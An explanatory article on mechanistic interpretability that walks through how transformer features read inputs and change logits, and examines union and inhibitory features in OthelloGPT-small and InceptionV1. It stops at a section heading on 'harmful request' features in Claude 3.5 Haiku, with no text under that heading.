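# Union features and inhibitory features in transformer circuits

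## How features in a transformer read inputs and change logits

A union feature is a unit inside a neural network that fires on every input in some category. An inhibitory feature is a unit whose firing lowers the score the network gives one of its possible outputs. Both terms come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs from its weights and activations. In this field, a "feature" is a direction in the network's activations, or a learned unit that reads such a direction, treated as one variable of the computation. Researchers have described union and inhibitory features in image classifiers, in a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and in language models. The same unit can be both, because "union" refers to the inputs that make it fire and "inhibitory" refers to its effect on the output. This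 is easiest to see by following one token through a transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### From a token to the logits

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the last token of the text "The shop closes late on Friday", the model looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treated the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect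 each other.

Each block of the model makes two additions. First come the attention heads, which move information between positions: at "Friday", a head might copy something from "shop" or "closes". Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. With x for the stream at one position:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

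x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both steps only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

After the last block the model normalises the stream: it subtracts the mean, divides by a measure of the vector's spread, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. It then takes the dot product of the result with the unembedding vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a logit, the raw score of that token as the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

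p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), with the sum over all tokens s

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Since all tokens share the softmax denominator, lowering one logit also raises the probability of every other token a little.

### The two sides of a neuron

An MLP layer is a bank of neurons, typically four for every coordinate of the residual stream. Neuron i has a vector of input weights k_i, a bias b_i and a vector of output weights v_i. The layer takes the dot product of k_i with the stream, which is large when the stream points the way k_i does, and adds the bias. A nonlinear function f turns the result into the neuron's activation. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that the bias acts as a threshold. The layer then scales v_i by the activation and adds it to the stream. Leaving out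 a constant:

MLP(x) = Σ f(k_i · x + b_i) v_i, with the sum over all neurons i

The neuron's read side, made up of its input weights and threshold, determines when it fires. Its write side, the output vector, determines what the firing changes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the input weights a key and the output vector a value. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, call them a reader and a writer.

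Geva and colleagues studied both the inputs and outputs of neurons in a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. To study inputs, they sampled 160 neurons at random, retrieved the training texts that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in the top 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 13 fired on texts that ended inside a time range ("between 3 pm and 7"), and one in layer 16 fired on texts about television shows. To study outputs, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's output embedding, which ranks the whole vocabulary by how much the vector raises each token. They then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to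 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. People could therefore identify input patterns at every depth, but the output vectors matched the next token only in later layers, and only for some neurons. The comparison also used only the top of each ranking, so it missed the tokens a neuron suppresses, which are at the bottom.

The same arithmetic gives the size of a push in either direction. If a neuron fires with activation a and writes v, it changes the logit of token t by

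a × (u_t · v) / s

where u_t is the token's unembedding vector with the final normalisation's gains and mean subtraction folded in, and s is the number by which the normalisation divides. This is the neuron's direct logit effect. With an activation of 3, a dot product of −0.8 and a divisor of 2, the logit falls by 1.2. The divisor depends on the whole stream, this neuron's contribution included, so the formula is exact only if one holds s fixed, as researchers usually do. It is always positive, though, so for a positive activation the sign comes from the dot product alone.

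A neuron in an early layer also changes what every later layer reads, and this can matter far more than its direct effect on the logits. Oh and colleagues trained three 405-million-parameter models and recorded every neuron's effect on later neurons and on the next-token logits. Most neurons acted by changing what later blocks read. Few had a noticeable direct effect on the logits, and most of those were in the last blocks.

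Many current models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes how they work. The model takes the dot product of the stream with a gate vector, passes it through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the stream's dot product with a second input vector. This second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. In the paper's example, the gate responds when a verb is due next, and the input and output vectors both point along the direction for "review". The neuron therefore strengthens whatever component the stream already has along that direction, whether positive or negative. Working out which logits a gated neuron lowers requires the sign of its activation as well as its output vector.

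### Learned features

Individual neurons are often poor units to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and calls such neurons polysemantic. Another neuron in the same network detects cars cleanly, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap does little harm to the network as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, but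 it prevents a researcher from telling which feature is present from one neuron's activation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training rewards an x̂ that is close to x and penalises activity in z. A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that a feature's row of the encoder matrix determines how strongly it fires, and its column of the decoder matrix is the vector it adds to the output. The row is again the read side and the column the write side. Because ReLU never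 returns a negative number, a feature can't add its vector with the sign flipped, as a gated neuron can. The dictionaries are large. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) both use transcoders with 163,840 features.

Learned features may not be as much better than neurons as the theory suggests. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that neurons and learned features scored in a similar range on all eight measures of the same benchmark. On one measure, which tests whether a classifier can predict a property such as sentiment from the activations, the SAE for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.879 and the model's neurons scored 0.876. They also found that most transcoder features had no close match among the neurons of the layer the transcoder imitates, and suggested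 that the transcoder may be inventing features. That is possible, but superposition would produce the same mismatch, since a feature spread over many neurons will not resemble any one of them. Researchers use both neurons and learned features.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

Because one feature adds a vector to the stream and a later one takes a dot product with the stream, the connection between two transcoder features has a simple form. Dunefsky and colleagues give the early feature's contribution to the later one, at the same token, as

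(early feature's activation) × (early decoder vector · later encoder vector)

The first factor changes with the input. The second is fixed once training ends. When it is positive, the early feature excites the later one; when it is negative, the early feature inhibits it. (Contributions from other positions pass through attention heads and pick up further factors on the way.)

Separating out the fixed part helps determine which category of inputs a later feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues examined a feature in the small language model GPT-2 that responds to word endings such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", most of them from Polish surnames. Suppose a test on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature drives some later feature. That test can't show whether English surnames would drive it as well, but we can check using the weights, which give every earlier feature with a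 positive connection to the later one.

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. An attribution graph is a version of this for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method fixes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt, which makes every direct effect of one feature on another linear. A feature's input before its threshold is then the sum of the edges into it. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the output logits, and error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. About a hundred features are active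 at each position, so the full graph is too large to read. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a graph for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas excite features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals together excite a group labelled "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention matters because the graph describes the replacement network and is only indirect evidence of what the original does. The researchers estimated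 that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When a feature fires and what it writes

The feature names in the Dallas graph are of two kinds. "Texas" describes the texts on which a feature fires, while "say Austin" describes what a feature does to the output. Similarly, "union" describes a feature's read side and "inhibitory" describes its write side. A union feature collects separate detectors of the cases in a category and fires when any one of them does. An inhibitory feature adds a vector that lowers a logit. A feature can have either property without the other. The table pairs two invented read sides with two invented write sides.

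| | Lowers the logit of "year" (inhibitory) | Raises the logit of "night" (not inhibitory) |
|---|---|---|
| **Collects seven detectors, one per weekday (union)** | Fires on any weekday name and pushes "year" down as the next word | Fires on any weekday name and pushes "night" up |
| **Reads the token "Friday" alone (not a union)** | Fires only on "Friday" and pushes "year" down | Fires only on "Friday" and pushes "night" up |

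Real features are rarely this simple. Most write vectors raise some logits and lower others, so a feature is inhibitory only with respect to a particular logit. Training also doesn't pair read and write vectors at random. Oh and colleagues found that in 83% of the neurons in their 405-million-parameter models, the write vector pointed against the neuron's own read vector, compared with half before training. But we can't tell from this whether a neuron lowers any logit. Someone who names features only from the texts that activate them would call both features in the top row "weekday names" and miss that one of them lowers a logit.

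## The Othello model in which both features were described together

OthelloGPT-small is a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. One of its learned features, which the model's developer called a union feature, fires on boards where the corner square A1 is a legal move. It feeds a second feature, which the developer called inhibitory, that fires on nearly the same boards and lowers the logit of A1. The pairing is odd because the model seems to compute that a move is legal and then lower that move's logit.

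### The model and its dictionaries

Othello players take turns placing discs on a square grid. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The original OthelloGPT, with 25 million parameters, takes in only lists of moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that earlier researchers could still read the board out of the model's residual stream. A linear classifier applied at the end of layer 4 could tell with over 99% accuracy whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player to move ("mine") or held one of the opponent's ("theirs"). Because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal, researchers can check any claim about what a feature detects against the true board, which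 is rarely possible with ordinary text.

OthelloGPT-small plays on a 6x6 board, with columns A to F and rows 1 to 6. It has 600,000 parameters, three layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 32 squares as possible moves. The model's top prediction is a legal move 99.3% of the time. Its developer trained twelve dictionaries: a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer's output, a transcoder on each MLP and a transcoder on each normalisation step, which is less usual. Each dictionary recovered at least 94% of the loss, meaning that when its output replaces the real component's, the model keeps at least 94% of the benefit that the component brings to its predictions.

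The normalisation transcoders are a convenience. Normalisation isn't linear, so the developer imitated it with a dictionary to treat it as another layer of features, but made no strong claim that this makes sense. This matters here because the union feature belongs to one of these dictionaries.

### A connection score from the weights

To find out which features feed which, the developer used a score called relevance. For an MLP feature f and an earlier feature u it is

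R(f, u) = e_f · d_u

where e_f is f's encoder vector and d_u is u's decoder vector, both scaled to length 1. This is the fixed factor in the connection formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, with the lengths of the vectors divided out. It runs from −1, when u writes exactly against what f reads, to 1. For an attention feature, the developer passed u's decoder vector through the head's value matrix, which determines what the head copies between positions, and compared the result with the attention feature's decoder vector. Where the head looks doesn't enter the score.

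Once the dictionaries exist, computing relevance doesn't require running the model on any games. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had already traced feature circuits in a six-layer Othello model, but their measure does require a game. For each MLP, they held every neuron's gate at its value on a given board, then divided the remaining, linear part among the earlier features according to how active each one was. The result holds for that board, whereas relevance gives one number for all boards but ignores how often and how strongly features fire. For example, an upstream feature with relevance 0.6 that fires on one board in ten thousand outranks one with relevance 0.3 that fires on half of them.

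### From A1's logit back to the board

The developer started at A1's unembedding vector and worked backwards. At each MLP or normalisation feature, they kept only the upstream features with the most positive and the most negative relevance. At each attention feature, they kept the top two. To see what a feature responds to, they averaged the boards on which it fired, weighted by its activation.

The edge with the largest absolute relevance leads from A1 to m2f683, feature 683 in the transcoder for the last MLP (the developer counts layers from 0). The path continues to LN2l2f256, in the transcoder for the normalisation step just before that MLP, and then to m1f145, in the middle MLP. m1f145 combines three pieces of upstream evidence to detect that A1 is empty, A2 is theirs and A3 is mine. A disc on A1 would capture A2, so the move is legal. LN2l2f256, the union feature, fires more generally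 on boards where A1 is legal. m2f683, the inhibitory feature, also fires on such boards, except when the model is predicting the last move of the game.

This build-up from simple facts to patterns is consistent with work on other Othello models. He et al. found that the first layers had features for the latest move and the middle layers had features for the state of particular squares. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) describes a similar progression from fixed properties, such as board edges, to changes in the discs.

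The two upstream features with the highest positive relevance for LN2l2f256 are m1f145 and m1f154. m1f154 detects the mirror-image pattern, with A1 empty, B1 theirs and C1 mine. The two features have about equal relevance, as the board's symmetry would suggest. The two features with the most negative relevance, m1f759 and a0f416h6, respond to a disc already on A1, which makes a move there illegal. LN2l2f256 therefore combines evidence for and against A1 being a legal move.

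The ReLU that sets LN2l2f256 to zero on other boards is part of the transcoder, not the model. In the model, the outputs of the pattern detectors add up along one direction until the last MLP reads the sum, and normalisation applies no threshold. The direction may well be a real variable of the computation, but the model has no unit at that point that switches on and off.

### Two patterns out of twelve

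The claim that LN2l2f256 fires on all boards where A1 is legal goes beyond the evidence the developer displayed. Three lines lead out of the corner, each with five more squares, and a move can capture one to four discs along any of them. That makes 12 minimal patterns, any one of which makes an empty A1 legal.

| Discs captured | Through A2 | Through B1 | Through B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 theirs, A3 mine | B1 theirs, C1 mine | B2 theirs, C3 mine |
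| 2 | A2–A3 theirs, A4 mine | B1–C1 theirs, D1 mine | B2–C3 theirs, D4 mine |
| 3 | A2–A4 theirs, A5 mine | B1–D1 theirs, E1 mine | B2–D4 theirs, E5 mine |
| 4 | A2–A5 theirs, A6 mine | B1–E1 theirs, F1 mine | B2–E5 theirs, F6 mine |

The displayed detectors cover the first two patterns in the top row. They cover none of the longer captures and none of the diagonal patterns, even though C3 and D4 hold discs from the start of every game. Detectors for the other ten patterns may exist but rank outside the top two. If twelve detectors wrote in perpendicular directions and LN2l2f256 read all of them equally, each would have a relevance of 1/√12, about 0.29, compared with 0.71 each for two detectors. The developer found much lower relevance values for the union feature than for the inhibitory one, and attributed this to the union feature drawing on several kinds of evidence. But detectors that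 write in similar directions can each have a higher relevance, so we can't infer the number of detectors from relevance.

The averaged boards don't settle it either, because they only show what the boards on which a feature fires have in common. If A1 is legal on 1,000 boards and a feature fires on 400 of those and no others, its average board will show A1 as always legal, even though the feature misses 60% of the cases. The developer's numerical criterion for the inhibitory features has the same weakness. It requires P(legal | active) to exceed 0.5, which measures precision rather than coverage, P(active | legal). It is also a lenient test of precision, since nearly half the firings could fall on boards where the move is illegal. A better test would take boards where A1 is legal through exactly one pattern and count how often LN2l2f256 fires for each of the twelve patterns.

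In the summer of 2024, researchers in the MATS training programme measured both precision and coverage in the original eight-layer model. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, they treated each MLP neuron as a yes-or-no detector and compared its firing with the patterns present in 60,000 board positions. They scored neurons by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is high only when both are high. They found 610 neurons that detected, with an F1 above 0.99, a group of patterns each of which makes the same move legal. The full-size board has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of them at that standard.

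This is much better evidence that OthelloGPT models collect patterns, though a neuron's group may hold only some of the patterns for its square. The researchers also had to discard neurons that were active on every move of every game. Some pattern is always present, so a neuron that is always active perfectly detects "some pattern is present".

Singh and colleagues looked for groups of patterns by fitting decision trees to the same model's neurons. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from the state of each square, the latest move and the discs just flipped. The branches that end in high activation can be read as a list of alternative combinations, any of which makes the neuron fire. Trees of depth 4 explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. But one can write any yes-or-no function of the board as such a list, so a good fit doesn't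 show that separate detectors feed the neuron.

Their ablations come closer to showing that patterns have their own detectors. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal and zeroed the neurons whose trees responded to one of them. They then compared boards where only the targeted pattern held with boards where only the control pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the middle 4x4, the logit of the legal move fell by 1.85 on targeted boards and by 0.68 on control boards. The move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of targeted cases, against 0.76% of control cases. This tenfold gap is the comparison most favorable to separate detectors, since the logit drops differ by less than threefold. In about two-thirds of targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. The neurons for different patterns are partly separate, and other mechanisms also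 contribute substantially to predicting legal moves.

### Why a model would lower the logit of a legal move

The evidence for what m2f683 writes is stronger. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity below −0.95 with A1's unembedding vector, so almost all of what it adds to the residual stream lowers A1's logit. The feature is in the last MLP, so no later layer can reverse this effect or use it for something else. The developer traced back from other squares' unembedding vectors and consistently found similar features.

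Results from the eight-layer model make it less likely that the suppression is an artifact of the transcoder, which might, for instance, have split a modest upward push into a large positive feature and a smaller negative one. The MATS researchers ablated the model's pattern neurons, which are parts of the model itself. Removing one lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average in layers 3 to 6, but raised it by 15% on average in the last MLP. The output vectors of the neurons in the last MLP pointed almost exclusively against the logit of the move whose patterns they detected. Singh and colleagues left this layer out of their layer-wise replacement experiments because it seemed to do "final output cleaning" that simple rules don't explain well.

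Both the developer of OthelloGPT-small and the MATS researchers suggested that the purpose is to spread probability evenly over the legal moves. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K.
2. K is typically large in the middle of the game and is 1 at the last move.
3. Before the last MLP acts, the logits of the legal moves don't give this even spread.
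4. By lowering the logits of legal moves in the midgame, the inhibitory features bring the prediction closer to it.

The training set-up guarantees the first step, and the second follows from the rules. The model would need some signal of how many legal moves there are, and the developer thought the model more likely relies on the position in the move list than on a count. Related models contain both kinds of signal. The MATS researchers found "clock neurons" whose firing depends more on the move number than on the moves played. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) describes a feature in a six-layer 6x6 model that fires when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. Neither study connected these signals to suppression.

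The fourth step is wrong if it means that lowering every legal logit makes the legal moves' probabilities more equal. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so an equal cut moves a little probability to the illegal moves but keeps the ratios between legal moves the same. Suppose 8 moves are legal with logits of 8, and 24 are illegal with logits of 0. Lowering the legal logits by 2 reduces the legal moves' total probability from 99.9% to 99.3%, and each still has an eighth of that total. If two legal moves instead have logits of 8 and 6, they split their combined probability 88 to 12, and lowering both logits by 2 doesn't change that split. They become equally likely only if the higher logit falls by 2 more than the other.

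So the hypothesis holds only if the inhibitory features fire harder for moves whose logits are too high. If A1 is legal along two lines, two pattern detectors may push its logit up where one would have been enough. They would also raise the union feature, and through it m2f683, which would then lower A1's logit more when the excess was larger. Training would favor this because, in natural-log units, the expected loss is 0.43 higher for an 88 to 12 split than for an even one, while the equal cut in the first example adds only 0.006. But the hypothesis depends on how strongly m2f683 fires on boards with two lines open compared with one, which the developer didn't report.

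m2f683 does not activate on the last move, but this is weaker support than it looks. If the one legal move has a logit of 8 and the 31 illegal moves have logits of 0, lowering the legal move's logit by 2 reduces its probability from 99.0% to 92.9%. Training would therefore push the model to turn suppression off on the last move, whatever purpose it served earlier in the game.

One rival explanation is that the last MLP corrects an overshoot on each square separately, whatever the number of other legal moves. An even distribution would then be a by-product of many local corrections. The eight-layer model does contain rules that overshoot. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one that applies when a player has just moved on A4. If B4 and C4 are both occupied, the rule pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is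 "mine", and later layers then correct the error. The MATS researchers had the impression that such rules often cancel each other, though they called the evidence anecdotal.

Another possibility is that m2f683 limits the loss from errors in reading the board. If the model sometimes wrongly treats A1 as legal, lowering the A1 logit makes those errors less harmful. On the last move only one square is empty, so there is much less room for such errors, and the feature's inactivity then is also consistent with this explanation.

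Ablating m2f683 alone wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because its write vector already implies that A1's probability will rise. The 15% rise in the eight-layer model has the same limitation, since the suppressors of the other legal moves stayed in place. A more informative experiment would edit the inhibitory features of all legal squares at once, in two separate runs. The first would delete their contributions. The second would adjust their activations so that every legal logit falls by the average amount for that board, which keeps the total suppression but removes the differences. If the features even out the distribution, both edits should make the legal moves' probabilities more unequal. If they only make the model less confident in general, deletion should shift probability from illegal moves to legal ones, and averaging should do almost nothing. Comparing boards that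 differ in K, but where A1's logit is equally far above the others before the last MLP, would then show whether A1's suppression depends on the number of legal moves or only on the size of that gap. The 99.3% accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because it measures only whether the top move is legal.

The developer ran no ablations or patching (replacing activations with those from another board), examined only A1 in detail, and called the work preliminary. The work makes a good case that the last MLP lowers the logits of legal moves, especially when combined with the ablations in the larger model, but the purpose of this suppression is still a guess.

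### Testing circuits near the output

Zhang has shown that causal tests on learned features are feasible in a 6x6 model. All six of Zhang's interventions used a single game, so they show that some features drive predictions, but not how many do. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one for "the latest move is square 32" and one for "the latest move is square 18". The total probability of moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that was legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, zeroing nine features related to one square at layer 4 changed the predicted moves, but the same kind of edit at layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that other features or later layers may compensate. Therefore, even if ablating m1f145 left A1's logit unchanged, that would not refute the path through the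 union feature.

Zhang found that features were harder to interpret in the layers where suppression occurs. Zhang fitted decision trees to predict each transcoder feature from about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game. The share of features that could be predicted with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last, while the average number of features active at once rose from about 14 to 228. Zhang concluded that complete circuit tracing is impossible for now because it requires interpretable features in every layer.

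Union features may account for part of this decline. Zhang's descriptions cover the occupancy of every square, but they describe legal moves only in aggregate, such as by their number and their spread over the board. Without an entry for "A1 is legal", a tree has to rebuild that fact in at most ten steps from the 12 patterns, each with three to six conditions. A feature with a very simple meaning could therefore score badly. Zhang found that missing descriptions were a bigger obstacle than the limits of single trees, and even a forest of a hundred trees failed to explain 13% of transcoder features. Singh and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their depth-4 trees can miss a neuron that needs five conditions to hold at once.

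Suppression also occurs between units early in the network. In the A4 rule, a second-layer neuron fires when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a first-layer neuron inhibits the second-layer neuron if B4 is empty. The first-layer neuron inhibits a feature, whereas m2f683 lowers a logit. Whether single neurons carry out such rules is somewhat disputed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, describes attention layers copying each disc's colour from earlier moves. Its author also proposed and then disproved a theory of how the MLPs compute which discs flip, and took the result as possible mild evidence against the single-neuron account.

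## Union features: one feature for many cases

The union feature in OthelloGPT-small adds up the outputs of earlier detectors and compares the total with a threshold. A unit with only two inputs shows what this arithmetic can do:

u = ReLU(w1·f1 + w2·f2 − b)

Here f1 and f2 are the activations of two earlier features, w1 and w2 are the weights of their connections to the unit, and b is the threshold. If each earlier feature is either off (0) or on (1) and both weights are 1, the threshold determines whether the unit computes OR or AND.

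| f1 | f2 | Output with b = 0.5 (OR) | Output with b = 1.5 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The OR unit fires when either input is on, but three times as strongly when both are. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, two weak inputs of 0.3 add up to 0.6 and fire the unit, although neither would fire it alone. The same unit can therefore act as a union or as a sum of evidence, depending on its inputs. The difference appears in Othello, where a corner can be legal along three lines at once, but not with weekday names, because a token can't be both "Monday" and "Friday".

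An OR with a flat output takes two units:

ReLU(f1 + f2) − ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1)

This gives 1 when one or both inputs are on. The subtracted unit fires only when both are on, so it is an AND with a negative output weight. The Othello model's inhibitory feature may perform this kind of correction.

A unit is a union only if each case can fire it alone, so w·f must exceed b for every case. If the threshold is 0.5, a detector with a weight of 0.4 and an activity of 1 can't fire the unit by itself. Background activity can also make the unit fire when no case is present. For example, twelve detectors with weights of 1 and background activity of 0.05 add up to 0.6, which is above the threshold. A union over many cases therefore needs detectors whose activity is close to zero when their own case is absent.

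### Dog heads and edges in an image classifier

The idea of a union goes back to work on the image classifier InceptionV1, which has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four of its layers. Over three layers, two mirrored pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, with negative connections between the pathways at each step. Both pathways then have positive connections to neurons that fire on a dog head facing either way. The researchers named this pattern "unioning over cases".

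InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a connection between two neurons has a spatial pattern as well as a sign. Some neurons in the circuit detect a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side. Left-facing and right-facing heads then excite the union neuron in regions that extend from the centre in different directions, so that both snouts end up at the same point.

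The mutual inhibition changes the logic. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other at full strength and the last neuron adds the results, its input is

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

This is 1 for a left-facing head, 1 for a right-facing head and 0 when both are equally present. That makes it XOR, "one or the other but not both", and the researchers noted that the circuit has some XOR-like properties. How close it comes to XOR depends on the strength of the inhibition. If each pathway subtracts only a fraction c of the other, the output with both present is 2(1 − c), which is 2 without inhibition, 1 at half strength (again a flat OR) and 0 at full strength.

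A photograph will rarely show both a left-facing and a right-facing head in the same place, because one head can't face two ways. Inhibition is more often useful when a head facing one way also partly activates the pathway for the other. Fur and eyes look much the same from either side, so a left-facing head might give L = 1 and R = 0.4. After full subtraction, the left pathway carries 0.6 and the right carries nothing.

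The evidence for the circuit is mostly the weights, along with images that the researchers optimised to excite each neuron and the photographs that excite it most. They had not yet tested the circuit by editing its weights. They also mentioned more direct connections from parts of the head to the later neurons that bypass the left and right pathways, so the union isn't the only thing that makes these neurons fire.

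A simpler union appears in the second layer of the same network. Neurons in the first layer include Gabor filters, which detect an edge at a particular angle with the dark side on a particular side. They almost always come in pairs whose weights are the negatives of each other. If one filter's response before its ReLU is r, its partner's is −r, and a neuron that adds the two gets

ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) = |r|

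A complex Gabor unit fires on an edge whichever side is dark. It also takes input from filters at similar angles, which makes it less sensitive to the edge's exact position. Here only one side can be dark at a time, so the circuit needs no inhibition between the two cases. The connections are also easier to read than the dog-head circuit's because this layer has a single weight between each pair of neurons instead of a grid of weights.

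Any one of the cases in a union can also turn a feature off. Two layers later, InceptionV1 has a detector for black-and-white images. Nearly all its large weights are negative connections from color detectors, so it computes roughly NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR ...).

### Features that look like unions

A feature can fire on every member of a category without collecting detectors of the members. It may instead detect one property that they all share. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use a simple model of categories that makes this difference exact. They write the direction for member i of a category as

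u_i = v + α r_i

where v is a direction that all members share, r_i is the member's own direction and α is the size of the individual part. All of these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For the category "fruit", u_1 might be apple, u_2 banana and u_3 pear.

Suppose one feature reads v and another reads r_1 + r_2 + r_3. On each of the three fruits, the first dot product is 1 and the second is α. With low enough thresholds, both features fire on all three, so lists of the texts that activate them would look the same. They differ on a fourth fruit with the same v but a new individual direction, where the first dot product is still 1 but the second is 0. For weekdays, one could give the model a made-up name in a sentence that makes clear it is a day, such as "The shop is shut every Blarsday". A detector of the shared property should fire on this name, but a union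 over the seven real names should not.

Transformers complicate this test because earlier detectors can all write along the same direction. The detectors for the seven weekdays might each add v to the residual stream, and a later feature might read only v. The later feature then detects a single property, but that property exists because the earlier detectors added v. The union happens when their outputs are added, as it seems to in OthelloGPT-small, so finding it requires tracing the connections back at least one more layer.

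Polysemantic neurons pose a different problem, because they satisfy the OR formula completely. Images optimised to excite InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no property common to all. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues list both such neurons and the dog-head neurons under "multifaceted" features, but call only the dog-head kind a real multifaceted feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines polysemanticity as the association of one neuron with several unrelated concepts. Applying this definition requires a judgement about which concepts are related. For example, the cat-and-car neuron would make a reasonable union of cat parts if it didn't also respond to cars.

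It seems better to judge whether the mixture is a single category by how later layers use it. If the neurons that read this one respond in the same way to cat faces and car fronts, the network is using the mixture as a category, even if it looks odd to us. If a later cat detector reads the neuron but stays off on car fronts, because other neurons that respond to cars inhibit the detector, then the network is separating the meanings again, and the shared neuron only stored them. Setting the neuron to zero wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, since that would remove its contribution for both cats and cars in either case.

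Olah and colleagues expected that the network might instead detect dogs with a loose sum of correlated cues. Such a neuron could respond to nearby eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. With a weight of 1 on each cue and a threshold of 1.5, any two of the three would activate it. On photographs of dogs, it would respond almost exactly as a union neuron does, because real dogs have all three cues. A picture with the eyes, fur and snout in an impossible arrangement would distinguish the two, because it would activate the loose sum but not a union of left-facing and right-facing heads. Another test is to cut the connections from the left-facing pathway. A union neuron should then stop responding to left-facing heads but still respond to the others, whereas removing a connection from a loose sum would not have this effect. The real dog-head neurons are probably a mixture, because direct connections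 bypass the two pathways, so it makes sense to measure how much of their activation comes through the union.

### "Harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

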